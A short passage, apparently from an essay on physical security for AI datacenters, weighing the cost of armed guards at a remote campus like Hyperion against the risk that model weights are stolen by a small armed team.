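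Three million dollars a year for armed guards would be about 0.01% of the $27 billion price of a campus like Hyperion, so cost is a poor reason to go without them at this scale. Guards still wouldn't be worthwhile everywhere, because six of them would lose half their fights with the four people in the example. An operator that wants better odds, or doesn't want armed guards, can keep its most valuable weights at a site near a large police force and use the remote campus for models whose theft it could tolerate.
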